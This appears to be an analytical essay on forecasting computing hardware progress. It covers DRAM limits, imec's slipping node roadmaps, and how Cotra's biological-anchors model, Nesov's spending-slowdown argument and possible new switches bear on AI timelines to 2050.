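Asterisk forecast that memory would become an obstacle sooner. Over twenty years, processor speed had risen 90,000-fold, but DRAM bandwidth only 30-fold. The largest training runs took about six months, and the chips spent perhaps 2.5 of those months waiting for data. The article calculated that training compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040 if that wait were never to more than double. These limits are almost exactly what the old bandwidth trend of 19 per cent a year (30-fold in twenty years) gives by itself.

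Training compute passed the first limit almost at once. Epoch AI has measured fivefold yearly growth since 2020, and at that rate training compute triples in about eight months and grows 125-fold in three years.

The calculation failed for several reasons. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which has improved much faster than ordinary DRAM. Bandwidth rose 2.4-fold from the H100 to Blackwell. Developers also bought many more chips, each with its own memory, so the total bandwidth available to a training run grew. And training depends less on bandwidth than running a finished model does, because it uses large batches.

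Asterisk mentioned most of the possible ways around the limit set by slow DRAM, including high-bandwidth memory and FlashAttention, an algorithm that had tripled the training speed of one small model. If such methods loosened the limit tenfold or more, it expected compute to grow by a factor of 100 to 1,000 by 2030. Even that forecast now looks too low, since compute grew 125-fold in only about three years. This shows how a correct observation about one component can lead to a wrong forecast for a whole system.

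Asterisk's forecast for chip density was too optimistic. It was that stacking and advanced packaging would make chips at least ten times as dense by 2030. On imec's roadmap, two stacked layers of A10 logic would be about 3.6 times as dense as the 3-nanometre generation of 2023, and A10 is not due until 2030 or 2031.

Asterisk forecast that replacements for the transistor would bring a gain of 5-fold to 1,000-fold, or none if they never arrive. Nobody can prove such a forecast wrong. Although it fairly describes how little anyone knew, planners can't rely on it.

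### A forecast graded by its author

The writer Veedrac is one of the few forecasters who have gone back to check their own work. In a 2021 estimate cited by Epoch AI, Veedrac argued that transistor density could probably still rise 20- to 100-fold, with the higher figure depending on how well chipmakers could stack layers. Veedrac also argued that people underestimate how much room physics leaves for improvement, and that money could still buy far more computing power if transistors stopped shrinking.

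Four years later, spending on AI chips clearly showed that the part about money had held. AI chips had also become much faster, but so much of the gain came from matrix units that Veedrac could no longer tell how much came from better transistors.

Veedrac's 2021 forecast was too optimistic about density. TSMC's 3-nanometre generation made the densest chips only about 35 per cent denser, and on-chip memory nearly stopped shrinking. Veedrac admitted underestimating the memory problem. The forecast underestimated DRAM, which it treated as no longer scaling. DRAM density has kept doubling about once a decade, and manufacturers now have firmer plans to build its cells in three dimensions. It is still too early to judge the forecast's claim about stacking many layers of logic.

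In 2021, several novel kinds of memory that keep data without power looked promising. Little has been heard of most of them since, especially after 3D XPoint, the best known, was discontinued. Veedrac had deliberately allowed for the poor record of novel nanotechnologies but later concluded that the allowance was too small. The most ordinary solution to a problem usually wins, and having ten possible solutions helps less than it seems to.

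A list of ten possible replacements for the transistor can make success seem more likely than it is. If each has a 10 per cent chance of success and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If the true chance is 2 per cent each, it falls to 18 per cent. It falls further if the candidates tend to fail together, and they probably do, because they all have to beat a transistor that keeps improving, and several have the same weakness, such as a low current or a slow magnet.

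### Roadmaps that slip

Chipmakers and their suppliers use roadmaps to agree on when new machines and materials must be ready. This makes roadmaps better informed than most forecasts, but their dates still slip. In February 2023, imec promised the A2 node by 2036 in *Smaller, better, faster*, with a new node every two to two and a half years. It still gave 2036 in June 2024, according to *CMOS goes 3D* (van Gerven, 2024). By 2026, imec had moved A2 to about 2041, so the expected wait had grown from twelve years to about fifteen in less than two years.

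The projected dates for other nodes have also moved. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*, which covers the 2022 edition of the roadmap, put A7 at around 2030. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* put A10 at 2028. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap* describes an edition between those and the current one.

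| Node | Editions of 2022 to 2024 | Edition in PC Gamer | Edition of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A14 | not given | 2027 | 2028 |
| A10 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030–31 |
| A7 | about 2030 | 2031 | 2033 |
| A2 | 2036 | before 2039 | 2041 |

The later a node was due, the more it slipped. A2 slipped by five years. Two of those years come from a later start, because the 2022 edition of the roadmap expected the 2-nanometre generation in 2024 and the current edition starts from 2026. The other three come from longer gaps between nodes. Even the newest dates are uncertain, since Wccftech's *Sub-1nm process node technology won't arrive till 2034* describes an imec roadmap with A2 in 2043.

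Forecast dates for physical dimensions have slipped further than those for node names. eeNews Europe's *IMEC semiconductor roadmap shows end of metal-pitch scaling* reported that the distance between neighbouring wires would reach its minimum of 12 to 16 nanometres in 2030. According to Always Be Curious, the 2026 roadmap doesn't reach that spacing until the A3 node, in 2038. IEEE's international roadmap has also pushed back its date for a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines) of 8 nanometres, from 2028 to 2033.

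IEEE's roadmap attributes part of this delay to better packaging and cell design, which make smaller wires less urgent. Backside power delivery, for instance, shrinks a cell without shrinking any line in it. EUV lithography was also late partly because manufacturers kept finding cheaper ways to manage without it. The same may be happening with its successor, High-NA EUV. In 2023, imec expected High-NA machines to be in volume production in 2025 or 2026, but the current roadmap has them starting at A14, in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. A missed date can therefore mean either that a step was too hard or that nobody needed it yet. The delay in density is less ambiguous, because the combined gains from all these methods are still arriving later than planned.

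### Why the two kinds of forecast fail differently

Forecasters who predict the end of progress usually pick one obstacle and calculate when the industry will reach it. The calculation is often right. In 1995, IBM's engineers expected leakage to become unmanageable after 2004, and voltages did stop falling at about that time. Asterisk predicted that transistors would stop shrinking around 2030, and imec's roadmap keeps the gate pitch at 42 nanometres from A10 to A5. Forecasters go wrong when they infer from one component's limit that computing power will stop growing. Growth stops only if every other way of increasing computing power fails too, and forecasters can list only the ways already known. Such forecasts therefore tend to be too low, and the error is visible by the date they name.

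Extending a trend works as well as it does because it does not require knowing which route engineers will take. But the trend alone does not show what is causing it, or whether any of those causes are running out. PC Gamer notes that desktop processors went from about 1.1 billion transistors in 2011 to just under 18 billion, and extends this to about 300 billion in 2039. That would be a 17-fold increase, while imec expects logic to become only about three times as dense by 2038. The rest would have to come from using several times as much silicon in each processor. Forecasts of this kind tend to be too high, and the error can take years to recognize because dates slip by only a year or two at a time, prices rise gradually, and each delay can seem temporary.

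Examining the causes of progress can narrow the range of forecasts more than a longer record would. If AI chips keep improving by 49 per cent a year, their price-performance will rise 54-fold in ten years. If designers find no more one-off gains like matrix units and shorter numbers, the rate will be the 21 per cent estimated earlier, and price-performance will rise less than 7-fold. Both figures lie well inside the statistical range of 1.3-fold to 230-fold, so we can't choose between them on statistics alone. The better forecast depends on whether designers find more gains of this kind.

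A forecaster also has to avoid counting the benefit of a new switch twice. The price-performance of graphics processors improved from 2006 to 2021 through better transistors and better use of them, without a change of switch. If those improvements slow, a new switch might only keep price-performance on the old trend. Adding its benefit to the trend assumes that everything else will keep improving as before.

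## What would a new switch, or its absence, change in forecasts of AI?

A new switch would barely change forecasts of highly capable AI before about 2035, because factories could not mass-produce it in time. It could matter in forecasts for around 2050, especially if spending on AI stops growing quickly and software improves more slowly than it does now.

### Hardware in Cotra's model

The best-known forecast of AI based on hardware trends is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at the foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked when somebody could afford the compute to train it. Epoch AI explains that her calculation has two parts.

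In the first part, Cotra estimated how much training compute such a system would need with the algorithms of 2020, using six comparisons with biology. One of the lowest estimates, about 10²⁸ operations, comes from the computation a human brain does by age 32. The highest, about 10⁴¹, comes from the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She put most weight on estimates from 10³² to 10³⁷, which assume that the AI would need about as much processing power as a brain and learn the way neural networks do.

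The second part estimates when that much compute becomes affordable. Cotra assumed that:

- the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, until a dollar buys a million times as much
- spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles about every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP
- better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three and a half years

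Together, the two parts gave a probability of about 8 per cent that the compute would be affordable by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. Cotra's own median date was 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

New switches enter the forecast through its millionfold ceiling. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the gains that Cotra could identify for the first twenty years or so. Better transistors contribute only a factor of 3, and chips designed for AI contribute a factor of 6. Three more factors of 2 come from lower prices once chips improve more slowly, for example because companies can spread the cost of each design over more years of sales. Together, these gains multiply to 144.

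Computation would then have to become another 7,000 times cheaper to reach the ceiling. Cotra relied on unforeseen advances and new technologies for this. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists the technologies Cotra named: optical computing, three-dimensional circuits, reversible computing and quantum computing.

The energy limits described earlier suggest roughly when the price declines in Cotra's model would require such a technology. Five years of electricity for an H100 costs about a tenth as much as the chip. If chips became free and electricity stayed at the same price, a dollar would buy 11 times as much computing. If chips also became 200 times as efficient, the central estimate for the limit of CMOS, a dollar would buy about 2,200 times as much. Prices that halve every 2.5 years from 2025 would fall by that factor around 2053. The full range of estimates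 for the limit, 50 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency, gives dates between 2048 and 2059, and shorter number formats could delay the date further. CMOS could therefore in principle deliver the price declines Cotra assumed until about 2050. After that, they would require a technology that gets past the limit, or much cheaper electricity.

### How the assumptions have held up

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that prices had recently been halving only about every 3.5 years, and gave a chance of about 80 per cent that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. It also quoted her reasons for expecting faster progress, one of which was that the older, faster trend had lasted through more than one change of "hardware paradigm". This is weak evidence, since computers have made only one complete change of switch since fast growth began.

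In the short term, however, AI chips have done better than Cotra assumed. Their performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. This roughly matches an earlier prediction, made in one reply to the critique, that specialised chips and shorter number formats could keep AI computing ahead of the general trend for perhaps ten years, though not permanently.

Hadshar tested the model with other people's forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. Hadshar took their median answers, converted them into inputs for Cotra's model and kept everything else the same:

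| | Cotra | Superforecasters' inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Spending on the largest training run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Compute needed halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Probability that the compute is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

Spending explains more of the forty-year gap than any other input. Hadshar says the long-run disagreement about prices is mainly about whether new technologies such as optical computing will make computation much cheaper. The disagreement matters little at first, but over 25 years computing per dollar rises about 1,000-fold at Cotra's rate and only about 70-fold at the superforecasters'.

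The 2090 date is more useful as a test of the model than as a forecast. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimates had already passed that by 2023.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, found that Cotra had been nearly right about spending and hardware prices. Her large error was in software. She expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

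The same error affected a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's work to include the effect of AI on AI research. His median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, was 2043. A later recalculation with Epoch AI's growth rates moved it to 2030.

Newer models still include hardware, but usually as one input among several. A model by Epoch AI multiplies investment by hardware price-performance to get the number of operations a developer can afford, then adjusts it for better algorithms. It bases its estimate of the compute required on neural scaling laws rather than biology. These laws describe how performance improves with more compute. Other forecasters extrapolate trends in what AI can do, such as the length of the tasks it completes. Their forecasts don't use hardware as an input, but faster chips and higher spending helped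 produce the trends. If chips improved or spending grew more slowly, the trends might slow too.

Hardware accounts for about a quarter of the growth in training compute, and for a smaller share of the growth in effective compute, which also counts better algorithms. If each year training compute grows fivefold, algorithms improve threefold and hardware price-performance rises 49 per cent, hardware accounts for ln 1.49 ÷ ln 15, or about 15 per cent, of the growth in effective compute.

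### Why spending growth has to slow

Spending on AI has grown much faster than the economy, which can't continue for long. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) works out what happens when it stops. It compares the machines used to train leading models, from one with about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2022 to one planned for Abilene, Texas, in 2026 with 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips. Their computing power rises about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Their cost has been rising 2.35-fold a year, and the Abilene site would cost $22–28 billion.

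At that pace, a training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more useful. By 2035 the cost would reach $55 trillion, about two thirds of the world's economic output in 2020.

Once spending levels off, the computing power of a training system can grow only if hardware price-performance improves. Nesov assumes that it improves by 40 per cent a year. In this forecast, the computing power of training systems grows about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050. This date is very sensitive to the rate of improvement. The second increase would take 19 years at 49 per cent a year and 42 years at 20 per cent.

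Developers would also have less new text to train on. Nesov estimates that a model trained on the 2028 system could use 1,400 trillion tokens, far more than the useful text available, so even the same growth in compute might bring smaller gains.

Epoch AI expects a slowdown for another reason. Larger investments take longer to complete, and investors want to see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. Epoch AI estimates how long a company has to wait at each scale:

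| What the company has to do | Size of its investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million–$1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory substantially upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

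The wait grows by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and it was growing 2.2-fold a year. A simple extrapolation gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it to around 2035. This applies to a company's total compute, and training runs can grow faster for a year or two if they get a larger share of it.

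Slower growth in spending could also slow improvements in hardware. One commenter on the critique of Cotra's report, who works in the industry, noted that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. If price-performance improves only because companies keep building more expensive factories, its doubling time could lengthen from 3.5 years to about 20 once factory spending grew no faster than the economy. Another commenter replied that each new factory also produces much more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady.

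### The case against a slowdown around 2030

Nesov's argument holds only if AI does not become a transformative commercial success. If AI earns enough, investors can keep paying for larger systems, and if it makes the economy grow faster, the limit on spending rises. This is the strongest objection to the argument, because nobody can yet rule out such a success.

Commenters on Nesov's post noted that competition could also remove most of Nvidia's profit margin and make data centres 30 to 60 per cent cheaper. Nesov replied that even a 60 per cent saving would shorten the 22 years to the next 2,000-fold increase in computing power by only about three years. Another commenter expected chip production to keep growing by 30 per cent a year and the chips to improve by 20 per cent a year. Computing power would then grow by 56 per cent a year, and the 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years.

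Companies may also build faster than Epoch AI assumed. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although such projects normally take one to two years. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030. By November 2026, it expected the site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice that of the largest known site. Epoch AI had already acknowledged that waits might lengthen only half as fast as it estimated, but it still expected a slowdown.

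Growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Training compute has so far kept growing fivefold a year. The arithmetic makes slower growth in spending very likely at some point in the 2030s, but the year is uncertain. AI progress would probably slow later than spending. A commenter on Nesov's post expected that if compute growth fell sharply by 2029, the effect would become obvious only around 2031 or 2032.

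### Three illustrations for 2026 to 2040

Suppose that spending on training stays constant from 2026 to 2040. The compute a developer can afford then depends only on price-performance. These three cases are illustrations, not forecasts:

- At 49 per cent a year, the rate since 2023, a dollar buys about 270 times as much computing in 2040.
- At 20 per cent a year, it buys 13 times as much. This is close to the rate estimated earlier for Nvidia's chips without matrix units and shorter numbers. There is also a precedent for it, since AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) found that computing per dollar had recently been rising tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or by 15 to 26 per cent a year.
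- With a doubling every seven years, the rate at which density rises on imec's roadmap, it buys 4 times as much.

The last case is probably too pessimistic. Chips can get cheaper even when transistors barely improve, and Cotra's three twofold savings from stable designs would by themselves make computing 8 times cheaper.

The gap between 270-fold and 4-fold looks enormous, but better algorithms make it much less important for dates. At 49 per cent, with algorithms improving threefold a year, effective compute grows 1.49 × 3 = 4.5-fold a year. At 20 per cent, it grows 1.2 × 3 = 3.6-fold, and takes 16.4 years to reach the level that the faster case reaches in 14. The delay is therefore only 2.4 years. The table gives this delay for the two slower cases:

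| Progress in algorithms | Delay at 20% a year | Delay with a doubling every seven years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 years | 42 years |
| 30% a year (Cotra's assumption) | 7 years | 12 years |
| Threefold a year (recent rate) | 2.4 years | 3.5 years |

A new switch can be judged the same way. If hardware otherwise improves by 20 per cent a year, a switch that made computing ten times cheaper would be worth 12.6 years of progress if algorithms did not improve, about 5 years if they improved at Cotra's rate, and 1.8 years if they improved at the recent rate.

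The last row of the table probably understates the importance of hardware. At the recent rate of threefold progress a year, algorithms would become almost five million times as efficient in 14 years. Cotra allowed for a total improvement of between 10-fold and 100,000-fold, depending on the biological comparison, and algorithms would reach even the 100,000-fold limit in about ten and a half years. After that, only hardware and spending could increase effective compute.

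Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms, because they have to try them out. A commenter on Nesov's post guessed that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in two or three years. If slower hardware reduced that progress from threefold to twofold a year, the delay in the 20 per cent case would be ten years instead of 2.4.

### The dates side by side

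| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2028–2030 | Spending on training systems stops growing at its recent pace, according to Nesov |
| 2030 | Davidson's median for AGI, recalculated with measured growth rates |
| About 2035 | A trillion-dollar cluster, with the delays that Epoch AI expects |
| 2040 | Cotra's median for transformative AI, as revised in 2022 |
| About 2040 at the earliest | Mass production of a new switch for general logic |
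| About 2041 | Last node on imec's roadmap for the transistor |
| 2050 | Cotra's original median |
| About 2053 | Cotra's price assumption passes the estimated limit of CMOS |
| About 2090 | Median from Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs |

Anyone who expects highly capable AI before 2035 is forecasting what developers can do with transistors. Even if somebody demonstrated an excellent new switch tomorrow, companies would train the models of the early 2030s on chips whose manufacturing processes already exist or are planned. A specialised processor could arrive sooner, but it would have to sell in large numbers within a few years to affect such a forecast.

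A new switch could have a small effect between 2035 and 2045. The first products would compete with a mature technology, and most installed machines would still use transistors.

A new switch could have a substantial effect by 2050 if it kept improving. Suppose one reached mass production in 2040, offered the same computing per dollar as the transistor at first, and then improved by 49 per cent a year. By 2050, it would offer about 9 times as much computing per dollar as a transistor technology improving by 20 per cent a year, and about 20 times as much as one that doubled every seven years.

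The effect would also come when it was most useful. If nobody has built transformative AI by 2040, that will probably be because it needs far more compute than people now expect or because algorithms have stopped improving quickly. In either case, cheaper hardware would add more years' worth of progress than it does today. A forecaster who thinks transformative AI is very likely before 2035 can largely ignore new switches, but one whose median is 2050 or later should explain what will keep making computing cheaper.

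### Could AI speed up the search?

AI could shorten some parts of device research, such as the search for materials, which has held back both magnetic switches and 2D transistors. It could predict the properties of many compounds and pick out a few to test in the laboratory. It could also simulate devices, redesign circuits around an unusual switch, and write the design software that engineers need to build a processor with a new technology.

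Manufacturing trials would be harder to speed up. A wafer takes weeks or months to go through a factory, and engineers have to repeat the process many times to find out why some devices fail. AI could reduce the number of rounds by choosing better experiments, but each round would still take time.

Reliability tests have a similar limit. Even at full speed, the mechanical relays described earlier would need months to reach their projected lifetime. Engineers can test thousands of relays together, or use higher voltages and temperatures to wear them out sooner. But they can predict a device's lifetime in normal use from these harsher tests only if they understand how it fails, and for a new device they often don't.

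Manufacturers then have to build a factory. Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge plant takes four to five years, including preparation and construction. Delivery of the main manufacturing equipment alone takes 12 to 18 months. Epoch AI mentions that robots might speed up construction and AI might improve project designs, but calls this very speculative.

The slow steps limit how much time AI could save. Suppose a new switch needs 15 years to go from a promising laboratory device to mass production, with 6 years for materials and design and 9 for trials, tests and factories. If AI made the materials and design work ten times as fast, the total would fall to 9.6 years. Even if that work took no time, the total would still be 9 years. The split is invented, but any realistic one would include several years of physical work.

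AI would help the transistor as well. The same tools could find better contacts for 2D channels or improve the yield of stacked transistors, and engineers could use those results in existing factories. A new switch would gain on the transistor only if AI improved the new switch more, which is possible because researchers have explored new switches less.

An AI that could cut many years from the development of a new switch would have to be highly capable already. A switch developed with its help would come too late to contribute to the arrival of such AI, but could affect how quickly AI improved afterwards.

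### Does hardware set the pace?

Astral Codex Ten concludes that Moore's law "didn't end up mattering very much", because AGI seems likely to arrive before the law breaks down. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues against dating AI from curves of computing power, and has an imaginary Moravec defend his own graph. Yudkowsky doubted that hardware could determine the date because he expected researchers to find new methods that would make calculations like Cotra's irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten notes that no such methods had appeared by 2026, and that progress had come mostly from more compute and steadily better algorithms.

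People who think hardware determines how fast AI advances can cite the same history. Epoch AI notes that many of the methods behind modern AI were decades old before researchers had enough compute to make them work well. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's forecast was little more than the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, even very wasteful methods become affordable.

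The two sides are partly talking about different things. Compute has clearly mattered a great deal, but since 2020 developers have obtained most of the extra compute by spending more. Astral Codex Ten is therefore right about the price of hardware in the recent past, but its argument may not hold once spending levels off. If spending stopped growing and algorithms still improved threefold a year, annual price-performance growth of 49 per cent would supply 27 per cent of the growth in effective compute, up from 15 per cent now. At Cotra's slower rate for algorithms, it would supply 60 per cent.

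Cheaper hardware would also matter after someone has trained a highly capable system, because running each copy would take chips and electricity. A model trained on transistors in the early 2030s could be too expensive to run for many uses, and a more efficient switch in the 2040s would let people run more copies with the same amount of power.
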